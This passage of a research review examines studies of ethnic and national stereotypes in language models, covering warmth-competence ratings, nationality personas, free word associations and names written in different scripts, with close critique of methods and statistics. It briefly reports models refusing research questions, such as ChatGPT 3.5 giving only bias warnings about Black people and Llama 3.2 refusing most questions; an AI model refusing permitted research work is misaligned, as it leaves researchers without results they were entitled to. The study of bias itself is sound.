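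### Knowing a stereotype and endorsing it

The questionnaire asks how society sees each group, not what the respondent believes. A person can know that many Americans see Asians as cold without believing it. A model that gave every group the same warmth would answer incorrectly, because society does not see every group as equally warm. Bard's score of 4.18 for Black people may likewise be a mistake about American opinion rather than a sign of goodwill, although the 2002 student ratings used for comparison are dated and come from a narrow group.

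Jeoung and colleagues mostly present their results as evidence that the models are aware of stereotypes. They write that encoding stereotypes is "not inherently problematic" and that the harm comes from how people use the models. This seems right, since a model needs information about a stereotype to recognise it in a job advert or explain it to a student. But they also describe the scores as the models' own "perceptions" of groups, and the questionnaire can't support that reading.

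Kotzur, Veit and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments with a total of 1,648 people in *'Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not'*. Participants rated groups more negatively when asked for society's view than when asked for their own, but only on a dimension where the group already had a poor reputation. A question about society's view should therefore produce a colder score than a personal one for a group stereotyped as cold.

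The ethnic group being rated may matter here as well. Findor, Lášticová and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, assigned 1,269 ethnic Slovaks to rate either Roma or Hungarians, from either their own perspective or that of most people in Slovakia. Participants rated Roma more favourably when they answered for themselves than when they answered for most people. The gap for Hungarians was too small to be reliable, though the experiment did not establish that the two gaps differed. Some participants may have hidden their prejudices when they answered for themselves.

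Language models can also change their answers when a prompt names a different perspective. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had models rate speakers of Straattaal, a variety of Dutch used by young people from several ethnic backgrounds. Most models gave stereotyped ratings. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B went against the stereotype on five of six attributes, apparently because it reversed the stereotype when the prompt told it to respond as a member of the group, while its answers from other perspectives were neutral.

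Researchers can test whether a language model agrees with a stereotype, though it is disputed whether a model can hold a belief about a group. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (2024) collected descriptions of social groups and then asked Chinese models whether they agreed with those descriptions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier test, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 largely refused to agree with stereotypical statements, as evidence that the model looked unbiased.

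A model that refuses to agree with a stereotype can still reproduce it in other tasks. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each one. In one typical answer, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". It also more often recommended a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White one for an executive's. The word task forces a choice between two groups, so it exaggerates how often such pairings would occur in ordinary use. Its words, such as "glorious" and "tragic", also concern general pleasantness rather than warmth. Still, a model can describe society's stereotypes, reject them when asked and follow them in a decision, and a direct rating measures only how it describes them.

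### Answers from 193 nationalities

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, told five models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2) to answer as a person of a particular nationality and asked them about other nations. They used 193 nationalities, one for each UN member state.

The prompt gave a description such as "cultured" or "greedy and prodigal" and asked which nation came to mind, the reverse of the question in StereoMap. The researchers took 1,000 such descriptions from a website that draws mostly on old books, and four graduate students kept the 516 they agreed were clearly positive or negative. The study measured how often a model named a nation and what share of those mentions followed a positive description. To make regions comparable, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative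 descriptions and balanced the personas by region.

This measures general favourability, of which warmth is only one part. "Friendly" and "inhospitable and warlike" concern warmth, but "wise and scientific" and "stupid and indifferent" mostly concern competence, and the study doesn't score the two dimensions separately. The question is also about nations, so an answer of "North Korea" may reflect a view of its government more than of its people.

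The table shows the share of answers that named each region (the range across the five models) and the percentage of those mentions that were positive. The regions are the UN's, so "Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

| Region | Share of answers | GPT-4o | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 36–52% | 63 | 61 | 53 | 61 | 60 |
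| Asia-Pacific | 13–22% | 55 | 46 | 54 | 63 | 60 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 7–11% | 53 | 39 | 50 | 41 | 40 |
| Africa | 7–15% | 53 | 38 | 52 | 36 | 37 |
| Eastern Europe | 9–12% | 44 | 33 | 33 | 30 | 35 |

Kamruzzaman and Kim conclude that all five models favour the West, naming Western countries more often and more positively. The evidence on frequency is clear, but the evidence on positivity is weaker because Asia-Pacific countries scored slightly higher than Western ones in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The low scores for Eastern Europe are more consistent, and Russia accounts for some of them.

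GPT-4o's results also look more positive than they are. Qwen2 answered every question without refusing, but GPT-4o refused 6.6% of them, nearly all of which contained negative descriptions. Many of GPT-4o's invalid answers also followed negative descriptions. About 58% of all the nations it named therefore followed a positive description, so its 53% for Africa is below its own average.

Assigning a national persona raised the share of answers naming the persona's own region by an average of 34.5 percentage points, and its own country by 17.3. When the prompt said only "a person", the 20 countries named most often were all Western or Asia-Pacific. In the four cases that the researchers examined closely (American, Russian, Indian and Chinese), the persona mostly described its own country positively. The Indian and Russian personas were most negative about rival countries, Pakistan and Ukraine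 respectively. Personas were less consistently positive about their own region, and the American persona, for example, was negative about France, Italy and Australia.

### Comparison with opinion polls

To compare the personas with people, Kamruzzaman and Kim asked the models poll questions 100 times for each persona or country. The American persona ranked ten countries much as Americans had in a Gallup poll, with Spearman correlations between .76 and .88. But most of its answers were close to 0% or 100% favourable, so they differed from the poll results by 18 to 28 percentage points on average.

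The models did worse at predicting Pew's measurements of how people in ten other countries see the United States. Correlations ranged from -.06 for GPT-4o to .69 for Llama 3.1. Neither figure means much, because GPT-4o was 100% favourable for nine of the ten personas and Llama 3.1 for eight. Llama 3.1's correlation rests on lower scores for the Hungarian and French personas. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) also found that when two smaller models answered the European Social Survey using the demographic details of real respondents, their answers reflected assumptions about the country rather than the individual's attitudes.

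The two kinds of question gave very different results for the same persona. Asked directly, the American persona was favourable towards Mexico every time, compared with 59% of real Americans in Gallup's polling. In the word task, only 7% of its mentions of Mexico followed a positive description. Kamruzzaman and Kim found a similar contrast for France and suggest that the word task brings out associations that a polite overall judgement hides. However, the task itself may explain some of the gap, because a country appears in the results only if it is the first to come up for a description. If Switzerland or Japan comes up first for most positive descriptions, a country that the model would otherwise describe quite favourably will appear mainly after negative ones.

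## Free associations with 87 social groups

Kamruzzaman and Kim gave models a description and asked which nation it fitted. Researchers can also name a group and ask a model to describe it in its own words. A free answer isn't limited to the traits on a questionnaire, so it can show how much of a stereotype concerns warmth.

*What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025) examines free associations with 87 groups that matter in American society. The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.5, Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, all of which are now well behind the newest models. The prompt asked for 50 single-word characteristics that "most Americans would think describe" the group. To avoid relying on one label per group, the researchers used 1,366 terms in total. For example, they asked about "millionaires" as well as "wealthy" people.

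Ten of the 87 groups are racial, ethnic or national: American, Asian, Black, German, Hispanic, Indian, Mexican, Middle Eastern, Native American and White. The list also includes Jewish people and immigrants. When asked about Black people, ChatGPT 3.5 returned only warnings about bias, so the researchers had to leave that group out of its results. Bard's refusals in StereoMap left a similar gap.

### Fourteen dimensions

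The initial analysis covered ChatGPT 3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral, which gave 5,871 different answers. The researchers computed an embedding for each answer and used k-means to sort them into 59 clusters. They looked at the words closest to the centre of each cluster to decide what it was about, and ended with 14 dimensions.

Four of them are the parts of warmth (sociability and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness). The other ten are status, beliefs, emotion, appearance, health, deviance (how unusual a group is), occupation, family, geography and membership of other social groups.

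The number 14 is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers used software to compare numbers of clusters from 2 to 60 on many statistical criteria. Two clusters was best on six criteria and 59 was best on five, and the researchers chose 59 to keep more of the variety. Their 14 dimensions largely match a list that Nicolas and others had drawn up from people's answers. The researchers knew that list when they named the clusters, so the way they sorted the words may explain some of the agreement between models and people about topics.

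The researchers counted how often each topic came up using an expanded set of the dictionaries that Nicolas helped build. Together, the 14 dimensions covered about 90% of the answers. The four dimensions for warmth and competence covered between 54% and 63%, depending on the model, and were among the most frequent.

The share of words about sociability depends on how many words the model lists. Sociability accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT 3.5's first answers and 17.5% of its fiftieth. Morality also became more common further down the lists, while ability became less common. People's lists follow the same pattern. A study that collects five words per group will therefore find less warmth content than one that collects 50, even with the same model and groups.

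### More positive than people, with one exception

The table shows the average direction of the sociability and morality words across all groups, from -1 (all cold) to 1 (all warm).

| Source | Sociability | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| People | -0.02 | -0.09 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Mixtral | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 | -0.14 | -0.14 |

People's answers were close to neutral, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Mixtral used many more warm words than cold ones. Llama 3's answers were slightly colder than people's. The researchers used its base version, which had no chatbot training. They suggest that chatbot training makes models more positive, which fits Llama 3's scores. But the three models also come from different companies and learned from different data, so comparing the base version of Llama 3 with Meta's chatbot version would be a better test.

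List length may also explain part of the gap between models and people. Researchers usually ask people for one to ten words, but the models had to list up to 50, and the later words may be kinder or harsher than the first ones.

A positive average over the 87 groups can hide large differences between them. For example, ChatGPT described poor people more negatively than rich people on most dimensions. Similarly, a chatbot that describes every ethnic group politely may still describe some less warmly than others.

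### Direction and representativeness

The clearest results for ethnic groups come from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024). They separate direction from representativeness, their term for prevalence (the share of a group's words that concern warmth at all).

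Here are invented counts for two groups, each described in 50 words.

| | Group A (invented) | Group B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm words | 15 | 3 |
| Cold words | 5 | 1 |
| Words about other things | 30 | 46 |
| Representativeness | 20/50 = 0.40 | 4/50 = 0.08 |
| Direction | (15 - 5)/20 = 0.50 | (3 - 1)/4 = 0.50 |

Warmth is a large part of the stereotype of Group A and almost absent from that of Group B, but a researcher who checked only direction would miss this difference because both groups have the same direction. Direction is also less stable for Group B. If one cold word became warm, direction would rise from 0.50 to 1 for Group B but only to 0.60 for Group A.

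The researchers measured both properties in ChatGPT 3.5 and in SBERT, which produces sentence embeddings. SBERT can't answer questions, so they compared the embedding of each group's name with those of 27,075 common words, removed near-synonyms, and kept the 50 most similar words. In both models, direction explained only 4–5% of the variation in how much of a group's description concerned warmth.

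ChatGPT's warmth words for Christians and Hindus, for instance, had almost exactly the same direction, but warmth made up a larger share of the words for Christians. Its words for Asian and Middle Eastern people also had similar directions but different representativeness, for both warmth and competence. Nicolas and Caliskan cite research that found a similar pattern in people. Americans rate Black and Asian people as similarly neutral on both dimensions, but in their own words they say more about warmth for Black people and more about competence for Asian people.

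Some of the other examples are weaker. The paper treats welfare recipients and unemployed people as similar in direction because the difference between them was not statistically significant. But that difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call large, and the test may have missed it because each group had few terms. Nicolas and Caliskan themselves warn against relying on significance in these comparisons.

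Representativeness also helps to predict how favourably a group is seen overall. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate how American society views each group, from 1 to 5. The direction of the warmth and competence words explained 14% of the variation in these ratings. Adding representativeness raised this to 20%, and giving direction more weight when a larger share of the words concerned that dimension raised it to 32%. The figures were similar (17%, 23% and 32%) when ChatGPT's words were used to predict ratings from a sample of 1,790 Americans. A few cold words are therefore a weak predictor of the overall view of a group that people and models mostly describe in other terms.

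Among groups with the same direction, those described more often in terms of warmth had lower overall ratings. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that this is because stereotypes about warmth are more negative than other stereotypes. That explanation fits people's responses better than ChatGPT 3.5's, because the model's words about sociability and morality were slightly more positive than its average answer.

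The participants also listed four words each for some of the groups, so their answers could be compared directly with ChatGPT's. For warmth, the two sets of answers correlated at .35 on direction (whether the group is seen as warm or cold) and .44 on representativeness (how much of the stereotype is about warmth). For competence, both correlations were about .50. The questions differed slightly, because participants wrote what they spontaneously thought, while ChatGPT was asked to report what most Americans would think.

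### Asian, Hispanic and White surnames

Nicolas and Caliskan repeated the experiment with surnames common among Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. The warmth results were as follows.

| Model | Surnames | Direction | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Asian | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Hispanic | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | White | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| SBERT | Asian | -0.30 | 0.12 |
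| SBERT | Hispanic | -0.49 | 0.08 |
| SBERT | White | -0.54 | 0.15 |

ChatGPT's scores for Asian surnames were reliably lower than for the other two sets on both measures. In a full list of 50 words, these scores would amount to about nine warm words and two cold ones for an Asian surname, compared with about 20 warm words and at most one cold one for a White surname. The difference is mostly due to fewer warm words rather than insults, which resembles the stereotype of Asian Americans as aloof more than a stereotype of them as hostile.

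ChatGPT's competence words for Asian surnames were also less positive (0.78) than those for Hispanic (0.93) and White surnames (0.88), so the direction scores alone do not match the American stereotype of Asians as highly competent but less warm. Representativeness fits that stereotype better. For Asian surnames, ChatGPT used about eight competence words for every five warmth words. It used nearly equal numbers of each for White surnames and slightly more warmth words for Hispanic surnames.

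In SBERT, by contrast, all three sets of surnames had negative directions. White surnames had the lowest, but none of the differences in direction was reliable. The scores rest on very few words, since a representativeness of 0.08 to 0.15 means that only four to seven of the 50 words closest to a surname concerned warmth. The dictionaries also contain more cold entries than warm ones, which may have lowered the scores. Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that differences in training data or method could explain why the two models' results differ. They intended the comparison to test whether direction and representativeness are separate properties, and the results support that distinction better than they support any ranking of ethnic groups.

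The study did not include a set of surnames common among Black Americans, and ChatGPT refused to describe Black people as a category, so the paper has no ChatGPT results for them. Using surnames also causes problems because a name can suggest a famous person, a region or a social class as well as an ethnicity. Patterns that appeared for surnames did not always appear for the category terms.

### Predicting stories and other behaviour

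Nicolas and Caliskan report that the stereotypes models listed when asked about American opinion predicted the models' behaviour in unrelated tasks, such as writing stories about the same groups. This is evidence that the associations carry over to more ordinary writing. It is less specific to ethnicity, because the 87 groups also include criminals, nurses, children and drug addicts. Large differences between groups like these could make the lists predictive overall even if they predicted little about the ten ethnic and national groups.

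Stories can also reveal stereotypes without a list. For *StereoTales*, Giskard had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in 10 languages and looked for links between characters' demographic traits. It found over 1,500 statistically reliable stereotypes, many of them common to all the models. The harmful ones were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, so asking models in English about American opinion would probably miss many of them.

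Nicolas and Caliskan compared prompts about society's stereotypes with prompts about the model's own associations and found largely the same dimensions. But some dimensions came up more often with one wording than the other, so the prompt may affect how often each dimension appears more than it affects which dimensions appear.

Asking a model what other people think could also lead it to exaggerate. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed abstract art and inkblots to people and to two models, GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama 3.2 that can process images. They first asked for direct associations and then for predictions of how groups such as Republicans or introverts would respond. They had language models guess from the words alone which of two groups a prediction was about (chance accuracy was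 50%). Accuracy was between 57% and 79% for people's predictions and between 71% and 99.9% for the models'.

The differences the models predicted between groups did not match the real differences in the groups' answers, a mismatch Zhao and colleagues call "stereotype hallucination". Their experiment did not include ethnic groups, and guessing how introverts see an inkblot is harder than repeating a stereotype that appears in thousands of texts. The mismatch is still a reason to check models' reports about "most Americans" against surveys of Americans.

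### Whether an audit needs more than warmth and competence

Nicolas and Caliskan argue that audits (systematic checks of a model for bias) should cover more than one or two dimensions. The most obvious evidence is that 37% to 46% of the models' answers fell outside warmth and competence. This does not show that those answers do harm, since words like "tall" and "urban" also fall outside the two dimensions and most people would not mind them.

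Health is a better example of a stereotype that an audit of warmth and competence would miss. The average direction of health words was negative in people's answers (-0.75) and in those of ChatGPT 3.5 (-0.40), Mixtral (-0.50) and Llama 3 (-0.56). Even the chatbots that described groups warmly tended to associate them with illness when health came up. As an example for an ethnic group, crowd-workers in the study by Fraser and colleagues used the word "starving" for Ethiopians. A chatbot that used the word repeatedly would give a demeaning picture of Ethiopia.

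Geography may matter more for ethnic groups. ChatGPT used fewer competence words for Hispanic surnames than for White ones, and Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that words about foreignness may have taken their place. A model can treat a group as permanently foreign while describing its members as friendly and capable. In earlier research, stereotypes about geography helped predict which groups people would prioritise for protection from hiring discrimination, so this kind of content can affect decisions.

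The researchers' statistical argument that two dimensions are too few is less convincing. They predicted each model's overall rating of the groups from the general positivity of its words, then added the scores for the separate dimensions. This raised the explained variation from 24% to 53% for ChatGPT 3.5, from 28% to 43% for Mixtral and from 29% to 34% for Llama 3. But to show that two dimensions are too few, they would have had to start from warmth and competence, not a single positivity score, and then add the other ten. Much of the improvement could have come from warmth and competence themselves, since morality had the strongest link with the overall rating in ChatGPT and Llama 3, and ability did in Mixtral.

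None of these analyses asked people which associations are harmful. Giskard asked 247 participants and found systematic blind spots in the models' own judgements of harm. This is a problem for any audit that uses a language model to decide which stereotypes matter, however many dimensions it covers.

Warmth and competence are worth keeping as the core of an audit because they are among the most common topics in all three models, they help predict how people treat others at work and elsewhere, and researchers can compare the results with more than two decades of surveys. Scoring them separately also reveals trade-offs that a single positivity score would hide. In most models in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, for example, Chinese regions with higher warmth scores tended to have lower competence scores.

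Fourteen dimensions are also harder to measure well. A list of 50 words spread evenly across them would have three or four words for each dimension, so direction would be as unstable as it is for the invented Group B. An audit can reduce this problem by using many terms for each group, as Nicolas and Caliskan did, but some ethnic groups have few interchangeable names.

Splitting warmth into sociability and morality adds only one score and seems worthwhile. Morality was more strongly linked than sociability to ChatGPT 3.5's overall ratings (.24 compared with .09), and the two can differ within one stereotype. In *Spontaneous stereotypes*, Caldera and Mosso (2026) asked 245 young Italians for the words most commonly used about Southern Italians. The answers portrayed Southern Italians as more sociable but less moral. A single warmth score would average the two and could make the stereotype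 look neutral.

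## Names from nine ethnic groups in three languages

Nicolas and Caliskan tested surnames only in English and treated Asian surnames as a single set. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, separated Chinese, Indian and Thai names and asked the same questions about them in English, Chinese and Thai. They also varied the script the names were written in. The warmth rankings shifted much more than the competence rankings, and in one model Thai names went from last place to first. However, the researchers measured warmth by asking how "authentic" each person was, and authenticity can mean several things besides good character.

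### An earlier study of student names

The design comes from a study of five groups. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a student's first and last name in an English prompt and asked it to predict the student's school maths score, national maths competition score, hourly wage as a research assistant, and chance of becoming a chief executive.

Among male names, Chinese names ranked first and Thai names last on all four questions, none of which concerned warmth. For instance, GPT suggested paying students with Chinese names $20.40 an hour and students with Thai names $17.90. So the model did not apply the "model minority" stereotype of high-achieving Asians to all Asian groups.

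The paper reports GPT's competition scores twice, once in the main analysis and once alongside scores for mixed names, which combine a White first name with another group's surname. The table shows both sets for unmixed male names, along with scores from Meta's Llama 3.2, which refused to answer most of the other questions.

| Names | GPT-4o-mini, main analysis | GPT-4o-mini, beside mixed names | Llama 3.2 |
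|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 135.6 | 131.3 | 91.1 |
| White | 133.9 | 122.8 | 94.7 |
| Indian | 128.4 | 127.1 | 95.4 |
| Hispanic | 122.9 | 122.2 | 88.7 |
| Thai | 113.2 | 121.8 | 84.5 |

The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of GPT scores differ. Chinese names are first and Thai names last in both, but White and Indian names swap places, and the gap between White and Thai names shrinks from 20.7 points to 1. The bottom three groups in the second set are so close that their order means little. This matters for the 2026 study because it compares rankings, which don't show how far apart the groups are.

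### Twenty conditions

The 2026 study covers Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Jewish, Russian, Thai, White, Black and Hispanic names. For each group, the researchers combined 100 first names, half male and half female, with 50 surnames to make 5,000 full names, or 45,000 across all nine groups. They tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model.

English prompts used names in Latin letters. Chinese and Thai prompts used names in either Latin letters or the language's own script. These five combinations of language and script, each tested with two models and two questions, make 20 conditions. The 900,000 answers are therefore one per name in each condition.

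The paper uses "native script" to mean Chinese characters and Thai letters, which are native to the prompt's language but not necessarily to the name. A Hispanic name in a Thai prompt may appear in Thai letters, and Russian names never appear in Cyrillic.

The prompts gave only a name. One question asked for a predicted score in a maths competition, which stood for competence, and the other asked for an authenticity rating, which stood for warmth. The researchers then fitted a linear regression in each condition. In its simplest form, this is:

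score = baseline + group effect + gender effect + error

The baseline is the average score for a reference group, and the group effect is the number of points that another group's names add or subtract. Each group has equal numbers of male and female names, so in this form the group effects equal the differences between the groups' average scores. The researchers ranked the nine groups by these effects and compared the rankings using Spearman correlations.

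They also estimated the uncertainty of the effects by bootstrapping, redrawing the data at random 1,000 times and refitting the regression each time. All the regressions gave statistically significant results, but the answers aren't fully independent because many share a first name or surname. Each group's 5,000 names combine only 100 first names and 50 surnames, so each surname appears in 100 names. If a model associates one surname with a famous mathematician, 100 answers may shift together. A bootstrap that redraws answers one by one doesn't account for this, so it understates the uncertainty. The paper doesn't mention redrawing whole sets of answers that share a name.

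### Authenticity rankings

GPT ranked Thai names last for authenticity in English prompts and first in Thai prompts that gave the names in Thai script. Script alone had a large effect. When the Thai prompts gave the names in Latin letters, GPT still rated Thai names below average. In Thai prompts, DeepSeek ranked Thai names fifth in Latin letters and first in Thai script, where they scored six points above the average across groups.

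Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo describe DeepSeek's result as ethnocentrism, as if the model favoured people from the prompt's culture. That account fits Chinese names less well. GPT ranked White names first in both Chinese conditions. DeepSeek ranked Chinese names fourth in English and in the top two in all other conditions, including those with Thai prompts, where Chinese people are not the local group.

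Iranian and Russian names ranked low in both models. GPT placed them in the bottom three in all three languages, though Thai names were last in English. In Froehlich and Schulte's survey, German respondents also gave immigrants from Russia one of the lower warmth scores. As in Kamruzzaman and Kim's study of nations, the ratings may partly reflect views of governments.

When prompted in English, GPT ranked Indian names first for authenticity. Each of its three prompt languages therefore had a different group at the top in at least one condition.

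### The quadrant maps

The researchers plotted each group's authenticity against its predicted maths score and labelled the quadrants as in the stereotype content model. The table shows the positions they describe for seven of the nine groups across the five combinations of language and script.

| Names | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | Envy in all five | Envy in all five |
| White | Admiration in all five | Pity, or elsewhere in the lower half for maths |
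| Chinese | Admiration in some at most | Admiration in all five |
| Thai | Contempt in four, pity with Thai script | Contempt in two, and each other quadrant once |
| Black and Hispanic | Mostly low on at least one dimension | Contempt or pity in nearly all |
| Iranian | Mostly contempt or the lower part of envy | Mostly contempt or the lower part of envy |

GPT's placement of White names matches the 2002 American survey, but DeepSeek's maps differ from the survey. DeepSeek rated Chinese names high on both warmth and competence, and it rated White names as authentic but weak at maths.

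Black names often fell in DeepSeek's contempt quadrant. Their predicted maths scores were more than seven points below average in some conditions, the largest shortfall for any group on either dimension. Distinctively Black first names can suggest class as well as race, so these low scores may partly reflect the harsher American stereotype of poor Black people.

The quadrant labels overstate the data. The maps show how far each group is from the average, so some groups must fall below it even if the model rates every group favourably. "Contempt" means only that a group scored below average on both questions. The researchers did not ask the models about contempt, pity or any other emotion.

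A small change can also move a group into a different quadrant. Thai names appear in all four quadrants in DeepSeek, but they cross the competence line by moving at most three places in its maths ranking. Chinese names always rank first and Russian names second, and White, Hispanic and Black names always fill the last three places, which leaves Thai names between third and sixth in every condition.

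### Stability and inversion

DeepSeek's five maths rankings were almost the same, with every pair correlating at .90 or higher. GPT's formed two clusters, one of three rankings for names in Latin letters, which correlated at .94 on average, and one of two rankings for names in native script, which correlated at .97. Rankings from different clusters correlated at .66 on average. In both models the authenticity rankings were much less stable than the maths rankings, and GPT's were the least stable.

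Part of this difference may come from the questions. A competition score means much the same thing in every language, which is one reason the researchers chose it, but the meaning of "authentic" may vary. Groups with nearly equal authenticity ratings would also swap ranks easily, and the ranks alone don't show whether that happened.

The paper calls the effect of script on GPT "script-gated bias" and says that writing the same names in another script can produce "inversely correlated" rankings. It makes this claim while discussing maths, where the reported averages are all positive. To see what would count as an inversion, take the formula for the Spearman correlation of two rankings of n groups without ties:

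correlation = 1 - 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n³ - n)

For nine groups, n³ - n is 720, so the correlation is 1 minus the sum of squared changes divided by 120. The table shows the correlation for some simple cases.

| Change between two rankings of nine groups | Sum of squared changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring groups swap places | 2 | .98 |
| The first group drops to sixth and five groups move up one place | 30 | .75 |
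| The last group rises to first and eight groups move down one place | 72 | .40 |
| The whole order reverses | 240 | -1 |

The second case resembles the change in GPT's maths ranking for Thai prompts. When the names changed from Latin letters to Thai script, Chinese names fell from first to sixth and White names rose from third to first. Both moves are large, but the rest of the ranking did not reverse.

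None of GPT's Latin-letter maths rankings can be negatively correlated with its native-script ones. The average correlation of .66 covers six comparisons, each of the three Latin-letter rankings with each of the two native-script ones. The rankings within each group are nearly identical, so if one correlation were negative, the others would be low too, and the average could not exceed about .45.

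Any inverse correlation must therefore involve authenticity, and the researchers do refer to "hierarchy inversions in authenticity" in their conclusion. The one they describe in detail is the rise of Thai names from ninth to first in GPT. If the other eight groups had kept their order, the correlation between the two rankings would still be .40. It could be negative only if those groups had also changed places a great deal, but Iranian and Russian names stayed in the bottom three.

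Comparing only nine ranks is also a weak test of whether two rankings are related. The correlation must reach about .70 to be significant at the 5% level, and GPT's average of .66 across scripts is just below that. The movements of particular groups, each based on thousands of answers, are more informative than the correlations.

### Whether authenticity measures warmth

Of the traits in the psychologists' warmth scales, authenticity is closest to "sincere", a morality trait. Even if the measure works as intended, Russian names in the envy quadrant would mean that the models associate them with skill and insincerity. It wouldn't show that the models associate Russians with unfriendliness.

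Some evidence from people supports the link between authenticity and warmth. In *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit*, West, Zhang and colleagues (2018) asked 97 Canadians to read about Miguel Wong, a fictional student with Chinese and Mexican parents. Participants who saw Miguel as more authentic also saw him as more trustworthy (.65), likeable (.53) and warm (.53). The link with competence was weaker (.22). But many participants had read about how Miguel behaved with each side of his culture, and the authenticity questions were about whether he was "being himself with others". GPT and DeepSeek were given only a name, which is not evidence of whether someone behaves sincerely.

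With so little to judge, the models may have relied on another meaning of authenticity. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo cite *Disambiguating authenticity* (O'Connor, Carroll and Kovács, 2017) on the appeal of authenticity, but that paper studied restaurants, chocolate and stew. It distinguishes moral authenticity, which concerns sincere values, from type authenticity, which means being true to a category. An American steakhouse with leather booths and white tablecloths has type authenticity, whatever the owner's character.

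*Authenticity* (Lehman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), a wider review, makes a similar distinction. It sorts 327 articles by three meanings of the word. Only one, consistency between someone's values and behaviour, is a judgement of character. The other two are conformity to the norms of a category and a real connection to a person, place or time.

GPT may have rated Thai names written in Thai letters as authentic because they are good examples of Thai names, in the sense that a restaurant can be authentically Thai. This would explain why ratings of Thai names rose when only the script changed, without any change in how the model assessed Thai people's intentions.

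The same explanation predicts that GPT would rank Chinese names first in Chinese characters, but it ranked White names first. The explanation also can't account for why DeepSeek ranked Chinese names so highly in Thai prompts. The ratings may mix several meanings, and the mix may depend on the language.

A perfect translation of "authentic" might not solve this, because cultures differ in what they expect of an authentic person. West and colleagues describe earlier research in which people in Britain, Australia and Germany thought that someone who adapts to the situation has less of a true self, while Japanese participants thought the opposite. Researchers could test the measure by asking the models how friendly, honest and trustworthy the same 45,000 names seem, and checking whether those rankings match the authenticity rankings.

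### Why the script might matter

A change of script could affect the ratings simply because the model no longer recognises a name's origin. Native speakers checked the names in this study, but the researchers don't report asking the models which group each name belonged to. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, a study of a Dutch youth variety, included such a check for 80 names. It left one Dutch model out of the main experiments because that model's associations between names and ethnicity correlated negatively with people's (-.71).

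Models can have trouble with names in less familiar scripts. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) used Marathi prompts to test whether models could tell that two names referred to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari, the script normally used for Marathi. It still rejected more than 98% of the pairs that didn't match, so the change in script mostly made it less likely to answer that two names matched.

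GPT ranked Chinese names sixth for maths in Thai letters, possibly because it recognised them poorly. Poor recognition can't explain their similar rank in Chinese prompts with Chinese characters, where their origin is obvious. GPT's maths rankings in the two native scripts correlate at .97, so no group's rank can differ by more than one place between them, and Chinese names must have ranked between fifth and seventh in Chinese characters. In Chinese prompts with Latin letters, they ranked first or second.

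One possible explanation is that GPT learned the stereotype of the gifted Chinese student mainly from English text. GPT may associate a romanised Chinese name with a student abroad, while the same name in Chinese characters is ordinary in a Chinese sentence. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo similarly suggest that scripts signal cultural context, but leave the mechanism to later research.

Research on the internals of other models gives this idea some support. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for the parts of Llama and Gemma models that respond mainly to one language. When they rewrote Hindi sentences in Latin letters, largely different parts responded, and these barely overlapped with the parts for English. But *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cites evidence that a sentence written in two scripts activates many of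 the same features in both.

The two findings are compatible because Verma and colleagues studied only the parts of a model tied to a particular language, and models also have parts that several languages share. Neither finding concerns ethnic names. DeepSeek's stable maths rankings also suggest that a change of script need not change a model's judgement, however the model represents the script.

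Before the 2026 study, *Characterizing Bias* (2025) had also tested names that differed only in script. When it asked models to choose between Taiwanese names in Traditional Chinese characters and mainland names in Simplified ones, most favoured the Taiwanese names. When the researchers kept the names the same and varied only the characters, most models favoured the Simplified versions, which are standard on the mainland. Changing both at once hid the effect of script because the names influenced the choice in the opposite direction.

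Prompt language can affect stereotyping when a model sees a group's label instead of a name. In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) had four models write debates in seven languages and choose which group would defend a "stereotyped" position. The models' choices varied with the language, and bias was stronger in languages with less training data, such as Swahili. Like Bai and colleagues' word task, the prompt forced a choice, so the results don't show how often the models would stereotype anyone without being asked to.

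### The names and the two models

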